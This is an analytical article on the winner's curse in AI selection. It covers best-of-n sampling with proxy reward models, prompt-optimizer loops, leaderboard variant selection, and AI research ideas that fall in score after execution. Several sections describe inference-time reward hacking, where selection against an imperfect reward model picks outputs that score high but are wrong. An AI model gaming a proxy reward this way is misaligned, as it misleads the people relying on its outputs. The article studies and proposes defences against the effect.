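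Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the proxies but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. In their model, the true values of outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a dataset contains *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs. A share *p* of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no selection method that learns from the comparisons can raise the average true value by more than

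σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first term in the braces limits the gain when the buyer makes few draws, and the second limits it when the reward model has little training data. The second limit is about 3.3σ when *pM* is 100 and about 4.5σ when *pM* is 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by only about a third.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in step with log(*pM*). For best-of-n, this means making the number of draws roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. But the gold model is itself only a stand-in for true value, so if it and the proxy both overrate confident writing, the gold score will keep rising while people become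 less satisfied.

### When best-of-n is the best available rule

A buyer might accept some risk of decline if no other rule could do better. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) examined whether one could. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how likely the model is to produce the outputs the buyer wants. In the simplest case, one output is best and comes up once in *C* draws on average.

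Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) restate the result for this case in *Best-of-Majority*. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. If the buyer makes about *C* draws, the winner falls short of the best output by at most about ε√*C*, ignoring constants and logarithms. Di and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any rule can be in the worst case.

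The guarantee is weak unless the reward model is very accurate. If the best output comes up once in 100 draws and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.1. If ε is 0.05, it could be as much as 0.5, half the scale.

The guarantee also gets worse if the buyer makes many more than *C* draws. An output that turns up on average once in *n* draws can have an error as large as ε√*n* without pushing the typical error above ε, and a buyer who makes *n* draws will probably get it. In the example of the worthless outputs, ε is only 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, but ε√*n* reaches 1 at about 1,000 draws. The typical error is therefore a poor guide to the error on an output selected from many draws.

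Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n is no longer optimal under more realistic assumptions about coverage, and that it is certain to perform worse in some cases if n is too large. They propose another rule that limits how far selected outputs can depart from ordinary ones and does not get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes this rule as too conservative, because for most combinations of generator and reward model it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

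How well best-of-n performs also depends on the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates it by win rate, the chance that its output beats another method's, instead of by expected reward. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the losses. In the example of the worthless outputs, the best of 100 beats a single random output about 90 percent of the time, yet it is worthless almost one time in ten. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's answers but not for plans that cost a million dollars to carry out.

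### Is there only one peak?

A buyer who increases n until results stop improving is assuming that the curve has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem to support this: as n grows, the winner's average true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible patterns:

- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which the paper calls reward hacking
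- decline followed by improvement, which it calls reward grokking
- immediate decline

Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns for right and wrong answers. Drawing a second answer helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Whether further draws eventually help or hurt depends on which group has the more extreme high scores.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if their scores fall in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and nothing otherwise. The winner's average value is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. It falls from 0.59 with one draw to 0.37 with three, rises to 0.71 with 25, and falls back to 0.37 with 100, so a buyer who stopped after three draws would miss the best result. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The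 conclusion holds if the average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models but not guaranteed.

The same paper reports experiments on real reward models. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,600 responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model scored them. The researchers then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select among the responses to 800 prompts. In some runs, the true value rose and then fell, while in others the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, and choosing at random would have been best.

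### Choosing n, or choosing less greedily

The most direct remedy is to find the turning point and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this with the algorithm HedgeTune, which needs a sample of outputs with both scores and true values. Raising n slightly makes outputs above a certain score percentile more likely to be selected and those below it less likely. This percentile is about the 90th for ten draws and the 99th for a hundred. HedgeTune finds the n at which the resulting gains and losses in true value cancel out.

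The sample of true values is the hardest part of the calibration to obtain, because the outputs that matter are rare. Among 1,000 random outputs, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile. In the example of the worthless outputs, a sample of 1,000 random outputs has a 37 percent chance of including none of the bad ones, and a buyer relying on the calibration would then draw as many outputs as possible. A buyer with a limited budget for checking should therefore spend much of it on the outputs with the highest scores. The simplest way is to run best-of-n with a few different values of n and check the winners.

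Yano and colleagues try to decide when to stop without using true values. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for a prompt, treat the group with the higher average as the right answers, and apply the formula for *n*\*. This takes almost no computation, but it fails if the reward model gives wrong answers the higher average score, which is when a warning is most needed.

Another approach is to keep n large but select less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks an output at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). If three outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and λ is 10, it picks them 72, 27 and 1 percent of the time. A λ of zero makes every output equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. An output with an unusually high score is still the most likely to be picked, but it isn't picked every time.

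In one test of soft selection, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy perfect except among its highest scores, where they reversed its relation to true value. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent of responses, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onward. With the trained proxies, soft selection recovered the peak true value that ordinary best-of-n had lost by drawing too many responses. But the researchers needed true values to find the best λ, so soft selection still requires calibration.

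Smoothing can also do harm. Aminian and colleagues prove a better guarantee for ordinary best-of-n than for the smoothed version when the reward model makes no errors, because randomness then only makes the selection worse. They also compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts that invite harmful answers, using another language model to judge true value. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the damage. The differences were small in that case, with harmlessness scores staying roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 under every selection rule.

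Best-of-Poisson, a third option from the HedgeTune paper, draws one output plus a random number of others, taken from a Poisson distribution with average μ, and returns the highest scorer. In theory, the best trade-off between a high proxy score and a small divergence comes from multiplying each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ × score), which is impractical to do directly. Best-of-Poisson comes very close with only μ to tune, and its divergence is at most 0.007 higher for the same average proxy score. This trade-off is based on the proxy score rather than true value, so the buyer still needs true values to choose μ. The number of outputs to pay for also varies from one request to the next.

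### Distrusting unusual outputs

The previous rules treat all high scores alike. A selection rule could instead discount the high scores that are most likely to be wrong. Reward models tend to be less reliable on outputs unlike their training data, and large pools contain more such outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* therefore penalizes unusual outputs. It trains a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. Because this network is trained only on typical outputs, its errors are larger on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from each output's score and selects the output with the highest result.

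They tested the method with a three-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning). They had trained the second network only on outputs for GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
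|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 draws by almost ten points and also improved on the reward model's best result at any number of draws. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical output would have worked better. On BigBench-Hard, selection by the reward model alone cut accuracy to under 2 percent at 512 draws.

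One problem in the paper asks for the difference between two people's laundry, and the right answer is 100 pounds. Without the penalty, a long, step-by-step solution that arrives at 50 had the highest reward among 1,000 outputs. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The correct solution put its answer in the requested format and the wrong one did not, so some of the gain may come from choosing well-formatted outputs.

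The method needs no true values to train the second network, and scoring an output takes only about twice as much computation as before. The buyer has to choose the size of the penalty, but a fairly wide range worked well on GSM8K. The more serious drawback is that the method tends to reject unusual outputs. An unusual answer to a school mathematics problem is probably wrong, because such problems have standard solutions, but a delivery plan that nobody has tried may be unusual because it is better.

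### Choosing among frequent answers

When many outputs give the same answer, counting the answers is enough to identify unusual ones, without a second network. Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, but that answer may be a common mistake, which drawing more outputs won't correct. Di and colleagues combine majority voting with best-of-n selection in a rule called best-of-majority. It discards every answer that makes up less than a certain share of the outputs, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward.

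The rule works because a reward model that is accurate on average can still make a huge error on a rare answer, but not on a common one. Suppose a buyer draws 2,000 outputs and requires an answer to appear in at least 0.5 percent of them, or ten times. A bad answer that comes up once in 1,000 draws will appear about twice, so the rule will almost certainly exclude it. Under ordinary best-of-n, the same answer would have an 86 percent chance of winning if it outscored all others.

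Di and colleagues tested best-of-majority on competition mathematics problems (AIME24) with a four-billion-parameter model and 100 to 2,000 draws. Best-of-n tended to get worse with more draws, and majority voting did poorly throughout. From 200 draws on, best-of-majority beat both and didn't decline significantly. Its advantage was smaller in other tests, and with a weaker model on GSM8K it only matched best-of-n.

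This rule needs no true values either, except to set the threshold well. In theory, the threshold should be a little below the frequency of the best answer, but the buyer doesn't know that frequency. If the right answer to a hard problem appears only once in 1,000 outputs, a threshold of 0.5 percent will remove it along with the mistakes. The rule also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers but hard for business plans, which a program would have to group by main idea and could group wrongly.

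### Exact checks and imperfect tests

All of these rules are meant to compensate for an unreliable score, but some tasks allow an exact check instead. For example, a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. The buyer can then keep drawing outputs until one passes. Extra draws do no harm beyond their cost, provided that the formal statement expresses what the buyer wanted to prove.

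Tests for computer programs look similar but are usually imperfect, because a wrong program may pass all of them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) analyzed this case in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability *p*, correct programs always pass, and a wrong program passes with probability *f*. If the buyer draws until a program passes, the chance that it is correct is

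*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more samples can't raise this ceiling. A program that passes the tests is much less likely to be correct on hard tasks, where *p* is low. If *f* is 5 percent, a passing program is correct 83 percent of the time when *p* is 20 percent, but only 29 percent when *p* is 2 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more false passes on two standard sets of programming problems. As a result, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. The false passes could also have other faults, such as poor coding style.

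More draws can do harm if accepting a wrong program is worse than having none. If a task is beyond the model, so that *p* is zero, and *f* is 5 percent, the buyer has a 40 percent chance of accepting a wrong program after ten draws and a 99 percent chance after a hundred. Limiting the number of attempts protects the buyer, because a long run of failures is evidence that the task is too hard for the model.

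### How much a better scorer helps

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two scorers on the same models and questions. One is perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model, and the other is a reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. Both were used in beam search, which selects among partial solutions at every step instead of waiting for complete ones. With a width of *k*, the search keeps *k* partial solutions, generates *k* continuations of each, and keeps the *k* best of the resulting *k*² candidates.

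| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Step reward model, width 1 | Step reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the better scorer, a wider search helped all three models. With perplexity, it did nothing for one and hurt the other two. Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise, and derive a maximum useful number of candidates:

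1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)),

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But they concede that this is only a lower bound, since search may keep helping beyond it. Even noise also can't explain the losses by itself. If every candidate's score had the same kind of random error, picking the highest would be at least as good as picking at random. A more likely explanation is that wrong but fluent steps had systematically better perplexity than right ones.

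Dalal and colleagues suggest two warning signs that take little compute to check. The first is a small gap between the top two scores, which shows that the scorer can barely separate the leaders. In one subject, the gap was below 0.1 in 44 percent of the choices that used perplexity, and in one of those choices a wrong answer beat the right one by 0.009. The worthless outputs in the earlier example would not have triggered this warning at moderate n, because they usually have no close rival. The second is a pilot run on problems with known answers in which a search width of 2 does no better than a width of 1. In that case, the buyer should improve the scorer before generating more candidates.

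The reward-model experiments described here all drew outputs from models with at most eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a bad output may take more draws to appear. But its remaining mistakes may be more convincing, and a reward model could then score them above the correct outputs. A buyer therefore can't use the turning points measured on small models to decide how many outputs to draw from a leading one, and would have to check some winners from the model and reward model actually in use.

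## Choosing prompts and programs by a small test

Checking a winner is easiest when the proposals are instructions for a model, because developers can try each one on test items with known answers. In a typical setup, one model writes several new versions of an instruction, a program scores each version on a small selection set, and the highest-scoring version replaces the old instruction before the process repeats. Developers improve the code around a model, such as an agent's tools and memory, in the same way. Accuracy on a large held-out set is close to an instruction's true value, so researchers can directly measure how much the winner's selection score overstates that value.

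Selection sets are often small because every test requires at least one model call. *ESPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, uses 30 items to choose among about ten prompts. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses 24 tasks to choose an agent's prompts and keeps 500 for the final test.

Luck matters a great deal with so few items. Two instructions for the same model usually lead to the same answers, so their scores can differ only because of items where one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If two equally good instructions differ in this way on one item in ten, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points with 16 items and 2 points with 256.

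### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their main experiments, a small language model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The first instruction was one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the best-scoring rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, the items used to choose between instructions. Another 600 held-out items per task played no part in the choice.

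In exploratory runs, every rewrite was also scored on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When 16 items were used for selection, only 1 to 51 percent of the best rewrite's lead over its round's average was real.

When most rewrites are harmful, the scores of those that pass the test are especially misleading. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points. The rewrite will still score higher than the current instruction in 16 percent of tests. In those tests it appears about 4 points better on average, so the test overstates its effect by about 12 points.

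For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. They took the examples of mistakes from a separate set, so a larger selection set improved only the measurement. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
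|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so an operator watching only the selection score would have seen steady progress.

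The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it required 16 times as much scoring. It made no detectable difference on the mathematics problems, where the loops gained little with either set.

### What changes when the items are reused

The formula for how much a winner's score overstates its quality assumes fresh test items. Hu and Tang checked a version that accounts for the acceptance test, using a separate pilot to estimate the rewrites' true quality. For rewrites adopted in the first round with 16 items, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1. The predictions were much less accurate in individual settings. On Banking77, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 12.9.

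Later rounds break the assumption because the current instruction won partly through luck on the same items, and that luck still counts in every later comparison. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60 percent happened to get 12 of 16 items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70 percent must get at least 13 right to replace it, and has only a 25 percent chance of doing so if its luck is independent of the first instruction's. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

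Their data are consistent with it. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model with fresh items. But these smaller errors accumulate. The current instruction's excess was larger than the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten.

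Drawing new items every round would prevent lock-in, but it may cause the loop to adopt more bad rewrites. Hu and Tang tried it on TREC with 64 items and three runs. The loops adopted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence against fresh items, because those runs also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from in each round.

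### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published prompt optimizers. One of them, GEPA, has a model reflect on failures and write new instructions, adds promising ones to a pool, and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, its selection set. In these tests, a newer model with 4 billion parameters did the tasks and one with 27 billion wrote the instructions. The table shows average gains over the starting instruction after 1,000 evaluations.

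| Task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 items, the apparent gain on TREC was twice the real one, and on Banking77 almost none of the apparent gain was real. But the real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. Scoring a candidate on a small validation set takes fewer evaluations, so GEPA can try many more candidates. In runs of 2,250 evaluations, its pool grew to 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256, and the winners on TREC were about equally good. When the number of evaluations is fixed, it is therefore reasonable to search with a small set, provided that nobody uses the winner's score on that set to predict how well it will perform.

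A company that already has a competent prompt may be misled even more. When GEPA started from its own best earlier result, it appeared to gain another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77 when scored on 16 validation items. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. The formula also underestimates GEPA's overstatement. Where the overstatement was large, it was up to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA admits candidates to its pool partly for their validation scores, so luck on those items affects which candidates are in the pool before the final choice.

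MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before it searches among them, so it can't use compute saved on scoring to generate more. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five runs. On Banking77 with 16 items, it returned instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although they had scored 5 points better in validation.

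These results do not discredit the optimizers' published gains. *GEPA* (2025) reports accuracy on separate test sets and plots the gap between validation and test scores. Hu and Tang didn't test agents, whose results can vary between attempts at the same task. That variation would add noise and probably make the overstatement larger for the same number of tasks.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

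An operator could try to keep lucky rewrites out by demanding more evidence. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- **McNemar's test:** adopt the best rewrite only if its advantage is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 16 items, it has to correct at least five answers without spoiling any.
- **Select-then-confirm:** choose the best rewrite on half the items, and adopt it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
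- **Calibrated shrinkage:** use a pilot to shrink each measured gain, and adopt the best rewrite only if both its measured and its shrunken gains are positive.

None of these alternatives reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, calibrated shrinkage ended an average of 2.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, cutting the real gain from 13.7 to 6.3 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 1.8 for the larger one. It adopted only three rewrites across those 16 runs, compared with 41 under greedy acceptance.

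The stricter rules had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while calibrated shrinkage raised it by 0.28. Shrinkage did better mainly because it adopted a rewrite in only 8 percent of decisions, compared with 44 percent for greedy acceptance. More than half of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful. Over a whole run, such caution can reduce the total gain because a few early rewrites often bring much of it. Lock-in may also make greedy acceptance cautious already, which would leave fewer harmful rewrites for a stricter rule to prevent.

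*HERO* (2026) also has safeguards. It first compares four new prompts with the current one on the same 50 examples, can run up to two further batches of 50, and requires an estimated gain of more than one percentage point. That threshold is low for 50 examples. If two equally good prompts score differently on one example in ten, the difference between their overall scores has a standard deviation of 4.5 points from luck alone.

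ESPO draws 20 random resamples from its 30 items and chooses the prompt that wins most often. This shows whether a lead depends on one or two items. But every resample comes from the same 30 items, so a prompt that scores well on them by luck will tend to win the resamples too.

### Testing the winner on fresh items

A fresh test can correct the estimate of the gain even if it doesn't improve the choice. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on items that the loop had never used for selection. With 64 items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score rewrites. The table compares the resulting estimates over 151 runs, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

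| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 16 selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing on 64 fresh items removed the bias, but the typical error was still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. A test of this size can expose a false gain of 25 points, but distinguishing a gain of 3 points from none would take a few hundred items. Shrinkage needs no extra testing and nearly removed the average bias, but its estimates were off by as much as 8.5 points in individual settings because it can't detect luck that all the rewrites in a round share.

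An operator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the optimizer discarded a better prompt. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best saved prompt scored 2.1 points higher on the test data than the one the optimizer had returned. But that score was the highest of 5 to 17 noisy estimates. The advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for this, for example by choosing the best prompt on one half of the test data and comparing it with the returned prompt on the other half.

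*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of splitting into a reporting method called SIREN. Once an optimizer has finished, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of test items, and splits the pool in half at random ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies. The final estimate is the average of the ten results, reported with a confidence interval.

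They tested SIREN with eleven models and two optimizers on mathematics and law questions, using shortlists of six or ten prompts and more than 1,000 items. On average, the top prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and optimizer, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value.

Most of that difference comes from the choice of reference, not from a winner's curse. The reference is for a rule that picks prompts at random according to their weights, and SIREN's default weights are nearly equal. A prompt with 35 percent accuracy gets only about 5 percent more weight than one with 30 percent, so a good winner should score above the reference. When Xu and colleagues compared each estimate with fresh-data results for its own selection rule, the top score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. There was little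 overstatement to correct because the test had so few prompts and so many items.

SIREN's confidence intervals may be more useful than its estimates. In simulations with two nearly equal prompts, intervals for a rule that always picks the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. With soft weights, the intervals contained it 93.7 to 96.0 percent of the time.

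### A hundred similar prompts

*The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines much larger pools. The researchers recorded which items each prompt got right on three text-classification tasks with two small models, then chose the best of up to 100 prompts on samples of 20 to 200 items. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. For the best of 100 prompts on 100 items, it reached 8.8 points on one task.

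When prompts lead to the same answers, chance raises or lowers their scores together, so a hundred of them offer far fewer than a hundred chances of a lucky score. By the study's two estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, with an effective number only 2 to 4 percent of the actual number, compared with 14 to 24 percent for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases.

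A correction that ignored this similarity lowered the winner's score so much that it was worse than no correction. A correction that used the effective number had a mean squared error no higher than that of any of the other five reporting methods. But the effective number can mislead a buyer who puts it into a different formula. An accuracy score on 100 items has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so in the normal model the best of 3.5 equally good, independent prompts would be overstated by at most about 5 points, well below 8.8.

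The study also examines how to divide a fixed number of evaluations between prompts and items. On tasks where accuracy was already close to its ceiling, nearly all of the evaluations should go to more items. On a task with room for improvement, trying more prompts kept helping, even though the prompts were so similar.

### Publishing only the best of many variants

A reader who sees only the winner's score can't tell how much selection produced it. This was the central complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many unreleased variants on it and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which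 has its own models on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to cause a winner's curse. Margins of about 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies measured that imprecisely would score about 20 points too high. More votes reduce the effect, which LMArena put at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

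LMArena had a stronger case against the critics' simulation. Singh and colleagues say that testing 10 variants raises the top score by about 100 points, but elsewhere they say that testing 20 raises it by about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and a higher score that comes from a real difference isn't overstated. The 38-point gap between the two different versions may also partly reflect a real difference.

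LMArena also argues that the bias vanishes as new votes come in, but it disappears only gradually if the leaderboard pools old and new votes. An overstatement of 11 points after 3,000 test votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove this bias immediately.

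The two sides also dispute whether access was fair. LMArena says any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the main point, that companies have an incentive to submit dozens of variants if they can hide the low scores. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. A buyer who sees a vendor's best demonstration should likewise ask how many attempts the vendor made.

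Even a leaderboard that publishes everything can give too much weight to first place. In tests modeled on another public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paper recommends reporting the set of models that could plausibly be the best. A buyer could then choose among them by price.

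## Proposals judged before they are carried out

A developer can test a new prompt within minutes, but a research idea or a business plan may take months to carry out, so anyone choosing among such proposals has to judge them by how they read. To find out how well those judgments hold up, someone has to carry out proposals regardless of their scores and compare the results with the scores. Researchers at Stanford did this for research ideas from a language model and from human experts.

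### Where the ideas came from

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 experts in natural language processing $300 each to write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The experts had ten days and chose among seven topics, such as coding and safety. On average, they ranked their idea in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas, so these were ordinary ideas for them.

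The AI ideas went through much more selection. For each topic, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The same model then compared these in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas with the most wins entered the study. For a second group of AI ideas, one of the researchers picked the best by hand, and only 17 of those 49 were also among the model's picks.

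A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 expert reviewers scored the ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel, at about 5.6 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas.

### How the scores changed

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers within their preferred topics. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

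| Measure (1–10) | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on every measure. The experts' scores fell only on the overall measure, perhaps because reviewers are stricter with a finished paper than with a plan. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the experts' on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance.

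For a buyer choosing among AI ideas, the correlations are more worrying. Across the 24 ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. Each has a standard error of about 0.2, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. But if 0.17 is right and the two sets of scores are equally spread out, an idea that leads on expected effectiveness keeps, on average, only about a sixth of its lead after execution.

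### Is the fall a winner's curse?

The AI ideas in the study were not chosen by their review scores, but chance had an effect similar to picking the ideas with the luckiest reviews. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored higher than AI ideas in the first study as a whole, while the experts' ideas they carried out had mostly scored a little lower than the average expert idea. The AI ideas therefore started with a lead of 1.17 points over the experts' ideas on effectiveness, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in the first study. Scores that are high by luck tend to fall at the next review even if nobody runs an experiment.

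The next table shows how much of the AI ideas' extra fall this could explain at most, assuming the ideas carried out were really average for their source. The ranges depend on whether the comparison is with the AI ideas the model ranked highest or those the researcher picked.

| Measure | Extra fall of AI ideas | Most that luck in the first reviews could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0 to 0.1 |
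| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

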